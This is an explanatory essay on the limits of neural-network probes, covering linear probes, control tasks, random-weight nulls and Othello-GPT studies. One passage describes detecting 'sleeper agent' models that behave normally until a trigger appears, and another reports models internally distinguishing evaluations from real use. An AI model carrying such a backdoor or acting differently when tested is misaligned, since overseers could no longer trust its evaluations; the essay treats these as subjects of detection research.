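# Whether Probes That Match Known Structure Show What a Neural Network Computes

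## Probes and the claims made with them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every weight and every number the network computes, and still have little idea what those numbers represent. Probes are one of the most common tools interpretability researchers use to find out. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some property from the network's internal activity. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a sentence, or the contents of a square on a game board.

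Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probing to studies from about 2015 onwards that tested whether a classifier could recover properties such as grammatical category or sentence length from a network's activity. One of them, Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), used the word "probes" for simple classifiers that measure how well each layer of a network separates the categories the network is being trained to distinguish.

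When a probe's predictions agree with something researchers already know, some papers conclude that the network represents that thing and computes with it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add numbers, treats probe accuracy at or near 100% on fresh examples as enough to say that the model has formed "a clear and stable representation" of the information. That may well be true of addition, but probe accuracy only measures how well the probe predicts labels. Concluding that the network represents the information and computes with it requires several further claims, each of which can be false even when the one before it is true.

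### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of computations called layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain what a layer does. A component called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" can pick up information from "New" and "Orleans". Another component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the list at the final position to assign a probability to every possible next token, and a good network assigns a high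 probability to "Louisiana".

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, and in a large model each layer produces thousands of them. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for what the network has encoded about a particular sentence or board.

Attention and MLPs do not overwrite the list at a position; they add to it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer *k* is

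hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is what the attention component adds and mₖ is what the MLP adds. So the stream at any depth equals the original token list plus everything that every earlier component has written. This matters for probing because information can linger: something that an early layer wrote may still sit in the total after the last component with any use for it has run. Nor does anything in the sum mark out single entries as meaningful. As Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual axes, so a property may correspond to some mixture of thousands of entries. A probe is a way of searching for the mixture.

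### The linear probe

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

prediction = Wh + b

Here h is the activation, W contains the probe's weights (which are separate from the network's), and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no property, W defines a direction in the space of possible activations, Wh measures how far the activation extends along that direction, and b sets the threshold.

Suppose a network takes the moves of a board game as input and one of its layers outputs three numbers. A researcher wants to use those numbers to tell whether a particular square is occupied. She runs the network on several thousand games, saves the layer's activation after each move, and uses the rules of the game to label each activation according to whether the square was occupied at that point. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's parameters W and b until its predictions match the labels as closely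 as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the fitting gives W = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. If a new position produces the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and adding b gives 1.0. This total is above zero, so the probe's output is "occupied". Another position produces (0, 1, 1), which gives a sum of −1.5 and a total of −2, so the output is "empty". (The usual conversion turns these totals into probabilities of occupation of about 73% and 12%.) The researcher scores the probe by counting how often it is right on held-out pairs, which were not used in the fitting. If a square can be in three states, W has three rows, one for each state, and the probe's output is the state whose row gives the highest total. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this arrangement for a network trained on the board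 game Othello, with 64 probes, one for each square.

A good score means that the property is decodable, which is to say that a probe of this kind can predict it from the activations. A poor score does not show that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

A probe only reads activations, so researchers need an intervention to find out what those activations do. In an intervention, they change activations during a run and let the rest of the network compute as usual. They then compare the output with that of an unchanged run to see whether the change made a difference.

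### Validation and a uniform procedure

To validate a probe against known structure, researchers compare its readings with answers they can work out without looking inside the network. For the board game, they can do this by replaying the moves. A uniform procedure, by contrast, is one fixed rule that determines what any state of the network represents, without anyone supplying the answer for that case.

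Once a probe is trained, W and b are fixed, and Wh + b gives a number for every activation the network could produce, whether the input is a game or a cake recipe. This can make the probe look like a uniform procedure, but the formula gives no reason to trust the number on inputs unlike those that supplied the labels. Each probe also covers only one property. Because every new property needs new labels and a new probe, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, judges standard probing to be far from open-ended. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly object that probes can only find concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined precisely enough to build a good dataset.

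A probe can pass validation but fail uniformity, as some probes for truth have done. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations, and the probes scored well. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Random guessing would score 50% on an evenly balanced set.

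The original validation was sound as far as it went. The labels were correct and the probes matched them. The trouble is that many properties coincide with truth on a list of plain affirmative facts. A probe that picked up on whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would do very well on such a list, and would come unstuck as soon as the word "not" appeared. (Whether that was the property these particular probes had found is a guess. The accuracy figures alone can't settle it.)

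Herrmann and Levinstein make uniformity one of their four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. The same decoding scheme should work whether a sentence is about the locations of cities or the sizes of numbers. If the direction for truth flips when the subject changes, they count that as a different scheme. Their requirement covers only truth, whereas a fully uniform procedure would also have to cover other properties, including ones nobody had thought to ask about.

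None of this shows that a uniform procedure is impossible. Herrmann and Levinstein cite, as weak evidence against uniformity, work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes do better at later layers as sentences grow logically more complex. A rule that used the sentence to determine where to look, and then how to decode, could still be one fixed rule, though a more complicated one than Wh + b.

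### Five steps from a match to a reading

Getting from a matching probe to a general way of reading a network takes five claims. For the board game they run as follows.

1. The probe matches the labels. On positions that played no part in its training, its readings agree with the board.
2. The network uses the property. Its later processing depends on whatever the probe reads, so that altering this part of the activations alters the predicted moves in the way a different board would.
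3. The network runs an algorithm in which the property is a variable. It settles what is on each square, and derives the legal moves from that.
4. No rival algorithm fits as well. Other accounts of how the network arrives at its moves do worse on the same evidence.
5. The same way of reading holds where no labels exist.

A probe can match labels by computing the structure itself, even if the network does not represent it. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining someone who does not. As the subject looks at a German text, the mind-reader could combine the subject's reactions to various letter combinations into a pattern of brain activity that reliably accompanies verbs. The pattern would be real, but the subject would still have no idea what a German verb looks like. Goedecke's remedy, the usual one in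 the field, is to keep the probe simple and then intervene on the network.

Interventions also support only limited claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows refusal is decodable there. Changing those activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not justify calling this *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the effect to carry over to new kinds of attack. The same limit applies to the board game. A network that uses many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which might respond correctly to an edit on one square without computing anything that could properly be called a board.

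Even when a network clearly runs an algorithm, it may not be the one researchers expect. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A person might do it with ordinary carrying, but a small transformer learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Probes for the answer could not have distinguished the two methods, because both produce the same answer. Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability, in which evidence narrows the possible explanations to a class that all fit it, and more evidence is useful when it distinguishes among them.

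In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes them, the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent. The first two conditions correspond closely to claims 1 and 2. That paper disputes the third, on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. Some of the confusion in this area also comes from the word "representation" itself. Machine-learning papers sometimes apply it to any intermediate pattern of activations, whether or not the pattern stands for anything, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes, and in that sense every probe trivially reads a representation.

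Not everyone needs all five claims to hold. Someone who wants an alarm doesn't need to know the algorithm, as long as the alarm goes off at the right times. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The detector was a single direction, which the researchers found by comparing a model's activations on questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" when answered "yes" and when answered "no". They used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to build it. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 100% means that every triggered input ranks above every ordinary one. This is encouraging for the fifth claim, but the researchers had to know which inputs contained the trigger to compute the score. They also thought that the triggered inputs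 stood so far apart from the rest that many directions would have separated them.

### Reading beliefs and aims

Developers already rely on readings of internal states to assess their models. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic also used emotion probes to assess the welfare of Claude Mythos Preview, and intervened to inhibit that model's internal representations of being under evaluation. The strength of such findings depends on how many of the five claims hold for them. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, cites critiques of treating a probe score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

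A researcher probing for belief wants to know what the network takes to be true, but her labels record what is true. In the board game this matters little, because a network that plays almost perfectly is rarely wrong about what is on the board. With a model that may be mistaken or deceiving someone, the interesting cases are those where its beliefs differ from the facts. If the probe disagrees with a label in such a case, the probe may have misread the model, or the model may have the facts wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein handle this by starting with questions on which a capable model should have true beliefs, much as someone interpreting a stranger's language would start with sentences about whether it is raining. This gives researchers a starting point, but it leaves out most of the questions anyone would want to ask such a model.

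Goals are even harder to identify with probes. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system does not distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition would not show whether the system believes it, wants it or is supposing it for the sake of argument. A safety assessor would respond very differently to a model that believes a war has broken out than to one that wants a war. Chalmers's more ambitious proposal, a running log of everything a system believes and wants, would need a method for telling these attitudes apart. Probing suits belief-like states because facts about the world can supply the labels, but it is not obvious where labels for goals would come from without independent information about what the system wants.

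## What a successful decoding shows

A property is decodable from a layer, relative to a class of probes, if some probe in the class predicts it well on held-out inputs. Allowing more complex probes can therefore make a property decodable without any change to the network.

If the class of probes has no limits, nearly everything becomes decodable. For example, a game-playing network might have a layer that stores only the list of moves so far. A sufficiently elaborate probe could replay the game from that list and get every square right, even though the layer contains nothing resembling a board. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer loses no information about its input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

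Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a version of this for BERT, an early transformer language model. They measure how much the activations R reveal about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Processing a sentence can lose information but cannot add any, so the activations hold no more information about grammar than the sentence does. As long as different sentences always produce different activations, they hold no less either, because each set of activations picks out the sentence it came from. The two amounts are equal, whatever the property. Random weights would normally keep sentences distinct too, so on this measure an untrained network contains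 as much grammar as a trained one.

### Linear probes on untrained layers

A linear probe cannot replay a game, but it can still find properties that nobody trained the network to compute, as a very small example shows.

The XOR of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can decode XOR from x₁ and x₂ alone. To do so, its weighted sum would have to be above a threshold for (0,1) and (1,0) and below it for (0,0) and (1,1). This is impossible because, for any weights, the sums for (0,1) and (1,0) add up to the same total as the sums for (0,0) and (1,1).

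Now add one unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). (ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero.) A weighted sum of the three features gives XOR exactly:

XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on this layer would score 100%, though nothing in the layer was trained to compute XOR. The probe itself combines the units' outputs to get XOR. The added unit's weights were chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and almost any unit that responds nonlinearly across the four inputs would also work.

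The same three features also give AND, OR and every other way of labelling the four inputs, sixteen in all. With the extra unit, the inputs sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any set of those corners from the rest. Similarly, a linear probe can fit any labelling of N inputs in N − 1 or more dimensions if their activations are in general position, meaning that no point lies in the flat space through the others. Fitting the probe means solving N equations of the form Wh + b = y. In d dimensions there are d + 1 unknowns, so general position guarantees a solution for any labels when N is at most d + 1. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,097 such inputs, including a random one.

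Testing on held-out inputs exposes a probe that has fitted coin flips. It is less help with properties that vary smoothly with the input, because random layers can pass that test too. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, derive this from the theory of random features. Suppose a property equals an average over an endless supply of random features, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A layer with random weights is a sample from that supply, and a probe with the same coefficients computes a sample average, so its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of features. To read k properties, it is enough to have

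d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

features. Here K limits the size of any one feature, R limits how complicated the properties are relative to the features, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of drawing an unlucky set. The error covers the whole range of inputs, including the held-out ones.

The theorem does not establish whether real layers are wide enough for this to matter, so Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew random points in a square, passed the coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small ReLU network. They scored probes for the two coordinates by R², the share of variance a prediction explains (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean). With random weights, R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100. From that width on, probe accuracy could not distinguish the random network from a trained one.

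### How much of the layer a property occupies

Some people who say that a network represents position mean more than that a probe can find position somewhere in it. They mean that position is one of the main ways the network's activations vary. Kutluozen and colleagues define a strong form of this, the linear world model:

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

The activations f(x) are the sum of a constant μ, a weighted sum of the properties z̃(x), and a remainder ε(x) that is uncorrelated with the properties. The properties have been transformed so that they are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. The variance of the remainder must be at most σ² times the variance that the properties account for, where σ² is small for a good linear world model. When σ² is large, the properties can still be decoded, but most of the variation in the layer is uncorrelated with them.

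Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to tell these apart. The main one, reverse predictivity, turns the probe round and predicts the activations from the properties:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

R²_rev is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that the best linear prediction from the properties accounts for. Suppose a layer has 100 numbers with equal variance, of which two are the coordinates of a point and 98 are unrelated. An ordinary probe recovers the coordinates perfectly, but R²_rev is 0.02. Two properties can account for at most two dimensions of variation, so the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the layer's two leading principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary most). Spectral concentration measures how close those components are to being linear functions of the properties. The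 remaining diagnostic is transfer, which means fitting a probe under one condition and testing it under another, much as Herrmann and Levinstein did when they tried truth probes on negated sentences.

In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, an ordinary probe scored 1.000 on two trained networks that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 for the random network. The penalty probably makes a difference because reading a coordinate from a direction in which activations barely vary takes large weights, so training with the penalty tends to put the coordinates in the directions where activations vary most. The other diagnostics separated random from trained networks less well at this width. For example, the random network's spectral concentration had risen to 0.71.

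Pretrained vision models fell between the two extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and probed for the figures' positions. On a mid-sized version of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta, ordinary probes reached an R² of 0.91, against 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights. With a fixed probe setting instead of a tuned one, the random network scored only 0.33, which would have exaggerated the effect of training. Reverse R² was 0.19 for the pretrained network and 0.02 for the random one. When the researchers fitted probes on one style and tested them on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.46 for the pretrained network and 0.10 for the random one. Within the DINOv3 family, ordinary decoding improved with size, but reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so position accounted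 for a smaller share of the larger models' variation.

Reverse predictivity can also be higher for an untrained network than for a trained one. On dSprites, a benchmark of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such images, and an untrained network whose activations stay close to the pixels will preserve that variation.

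Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a network could encode a property faithfully along a curve and still score low. For example, if compass bearings were laid out around a circle, each bearing would have its own place, but the coordinates of that place would not be a linear function of the bearing in degrees. A low score therefore rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but not other kinds of structure. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, since a network could depend heavily on a direction that accounts for 2% of the variation in a layer.

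Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, also predict activations from properties, but use many at once to compare them. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Those figures cannot show which matters more to the layer, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The researchers' encoding probe predicts the activations from acoustic, phonetic, speaker, grammatical and word features together. They then remove one group of features, refit the probe, and measure how much more of the variance goes unexplained. Speaker identity contributed less than either phonetic or acoustic features, even though it was easy to decode.

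The contrast was sharper in a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers at well above the baseline, but removing the phonetic features made almost no difference to the reconstruction, whereas removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. The method also handles correlated properties, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when word features were already included, so the grammar that a probe decodes there is not just a by-product of recognising words. Shen and colleagues caution that these contributions depend on which features they included and how richly they described each one, and that the method does not intervene on the network.

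### Control tasks and description length

Another response is to measure how much a probe could have achieved by memorising. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for part of speech. They compared the results with a control task that gives each word a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

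| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task the three probes are about equally accurate, but the large MLP could have been almost as accurate on arbitrary labels. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise each word's label.

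A control task would reveal the problem in the XOR example, because a probe on the three features can fit random labels as well as it fits XOR, so selectivity would be zero. It would not do this for every random layer, because a property that follows simply from the input is easier to read than arbitrary labels, whether or not training contributed. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is fair if "encode" means "make easy to read", but too strong if it means that the network computed the property.

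Pimentel and colleagues also question why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since learning a language involves a good deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. It ranked worst in the comparison on selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

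Position, like word identity, is a shortcut worth controlling for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by telling early from late. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and success. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

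Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Suppose Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. The total cost is

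L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next. If the activations make the property obvious, the probe becomes accurate early and the message is short.

On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the message lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. (An alternative code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470. According to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), the block-by-block code usually gives the tighter estimate.) On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, yet the random tags still took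 far more bits to send. Description length is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how easily a probe can extract a property, though an easy property can have a short description in an untrained network too.

### The argument over simple probes

Many researchers prefer simple probes because such probes have little capacity to compute a property themselves. Another reason is that the later components of a transformer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they could directly pick up a property that a linear probe can decode.

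Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations hold, any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H_q is the probe's average prediction loss, so a better probe gives a tighter bound, and restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding it.

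The argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem limits its use. The activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence, so, as they accept, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. When they trained strong probes for part of speech in eleven languages, BERT gave higher information estimates in only five than fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every context. Some of the differences were negative, which the theory rules out for the true quantities, so even these probes were far from perfect. They concluded that the field should define ease of extraction properly, which seems right and is most of what defenders of simple probes wanted.

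How easily information can be extracted still depends on what extracts it, and using a linear probe means guessing that the rest of the network reads the layer linearly. If the network encodes something along a curve and decodes it with several later layers, a linear probe may miss it. Choosing simple probes therefore assumes something about the network that the probing was supposed to find out. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to justify the assumption with a theory that linear decodability follows from constraints in the architecture. If the theory holds, linear probes should miss less of what a network has learned, but they could still find things it has not learned, as in the XOR example.

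### Dead salmon and statistical tests

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

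*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods for matching a network to an algorithm can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit alternative account of the computation, known as a null. For probing, the simplest null is the same architecture with random weights. A researcher trains probes on B such networks and calculates

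p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised copies at any layer. For part of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about part of speech, but much of it is already available in the list of numbers for each token before the first layer runs, and random layers preserve it. A probe can therefore beat guessing by using information that was already in the network's input.

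The remaining test concerned Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do add some geographic information, but much of what the probe reads is already in the embeddings. The test could separate the layers' contribution from the embeddings' because the null kept the trained embeddings.

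Different nulls test different things, and the paper asks researchers to say which they used. Randomising a single block of layers tests what that block adds. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising labels and randomising representations are equivalent controls, but an untrained network's representations are not random in that sense, because they still depend on the input. Some nulls are no use for some methods. For example, *Dead Salmons* lists random rotations of the activations among its low-compute options, but a rotation leaves an ordinary linear probe's best score unchanged, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions.

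A network's own earlier checkpoints can serve as nulls too. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds artificial signals to a model's activations and trains probes to decode them later in the network. In a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 18.3% before training to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. With a signal twice as strong, accuracy in the untrained model was 30.5%. Accuracy did not improve steadily with further training, and at some signal strengths it was higher at an early checkpoint than at the end of the first stage of training.

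Beating a null of this kind shows that training made the property easier to decode. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this a low bar. It says that when researchers cite linear decodability as evidence that a network computes a concept, their claim doesn't match what they measured. Explicit nulls address much of this mismatch, according to the paper, but the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

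## Games, grid worlds and orbits whose structure is known

The board game in the earlier examples stands in for Othello, a common testbed for probes. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change squares far from where the disc is placed, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

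### Probing Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, and each token stood for a move to one of the 60 playable squares (the middle four start occupied). The model was given no board or rules, not even which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

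Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, but on the random network they were still wrong at least 25.4% of the time, so training Othello-GPT had made the board easier to extract. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

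They also intervened on the network by picking one square in a given position and adjusting the activations step by step until the probe classified that square as holding a different disc. They repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, and counted wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have memorised them from its training games. The average for these was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the intervention.

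### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They report these accuracies at the best layer for each probe:

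| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic behind the difference is short. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then

c = t × m

where c is +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores m along some direction. On black's turns that direction points towards "black", and on white's turns it points towards "white", so over a whole game it is useless for predicting colour. This is the XOR problem again. A two-layer probe can combine t and m, and Li and colleagues' probes may well have done so, in which case the nonlinearity was in the probe.

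So whether the representation looked linear depended on which labels the investigators chose. The weights and games were the same, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A researcher who used only linear probes and colour labels would have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracks the board.

Someone who tries enough labellings will eventually find one that a linear probe fits, even if it has nothing to do with how the network works. The interventions make that explanation less likely here. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream and got 0.10 errors on average when changing a disc's owner, against 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc gave 0.02 errors, against 2.73. Because the edit is so simple, the editing method itself is unlikely to explain these results. Their random-network baseline is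 less helpful because it scored about 35%, which is worse than always answering "empty" (right about 53% of the time, on Li and colleagues' figures).

Accuracy per square can also make a probe look better than it is. At the earliest layer tested, the linear probe with the new labels was right on 90.9% of squares, which means it got about six squares wrong per board on average. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. Evidently a network can estimate much of the board without doing anything like replaying the game.

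### One general rule or many local ones

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism". For Othello, this would mean that reading the board from the network after a move gives the same result as reading it before the move and then applying the rules. A network could meet this condition without containing the rules in any general form.

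Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot work out the board as a person would, by applying the flipping rule move by move from the opening position, because it would need as many layers as there are moves. They found a direction for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it changed the predicted moves much as un-flipping a disc would (0.49 errors against 1.69).

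The network's method instead seems to be much more piecemeal. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found a neuron that fires when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This resembles the flipping rule, but the neuron covers only one stretch of one row and fires regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4. Other neurons have to correct its mistakes, and presumably still others handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

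Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, predicted each neuron's activity with a decision tree that applies up to four yes-or-no tests to the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule was that the pieces on a particular diagonal make a move on a particular square legal.

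To test these rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that would each make a move to a given square legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one of them. Averaged over the 48 squares outside the central area, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern, and in 8% of positions with the other pattern. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the probability did not fall that far in about two-thirds of the targeted cases, and the researchers infer that there are other mechanisms they have not found. More than half the neurons in the layer also lack a good tree.

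The network does not always work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's own output step would give the right moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Most empty squares may be legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut could be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use more than one route. A probe's 99.6% accuracy at reading the board does not show how many routes the network uses or whether it works out the board before the moves.

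### A grid world with swapped commands

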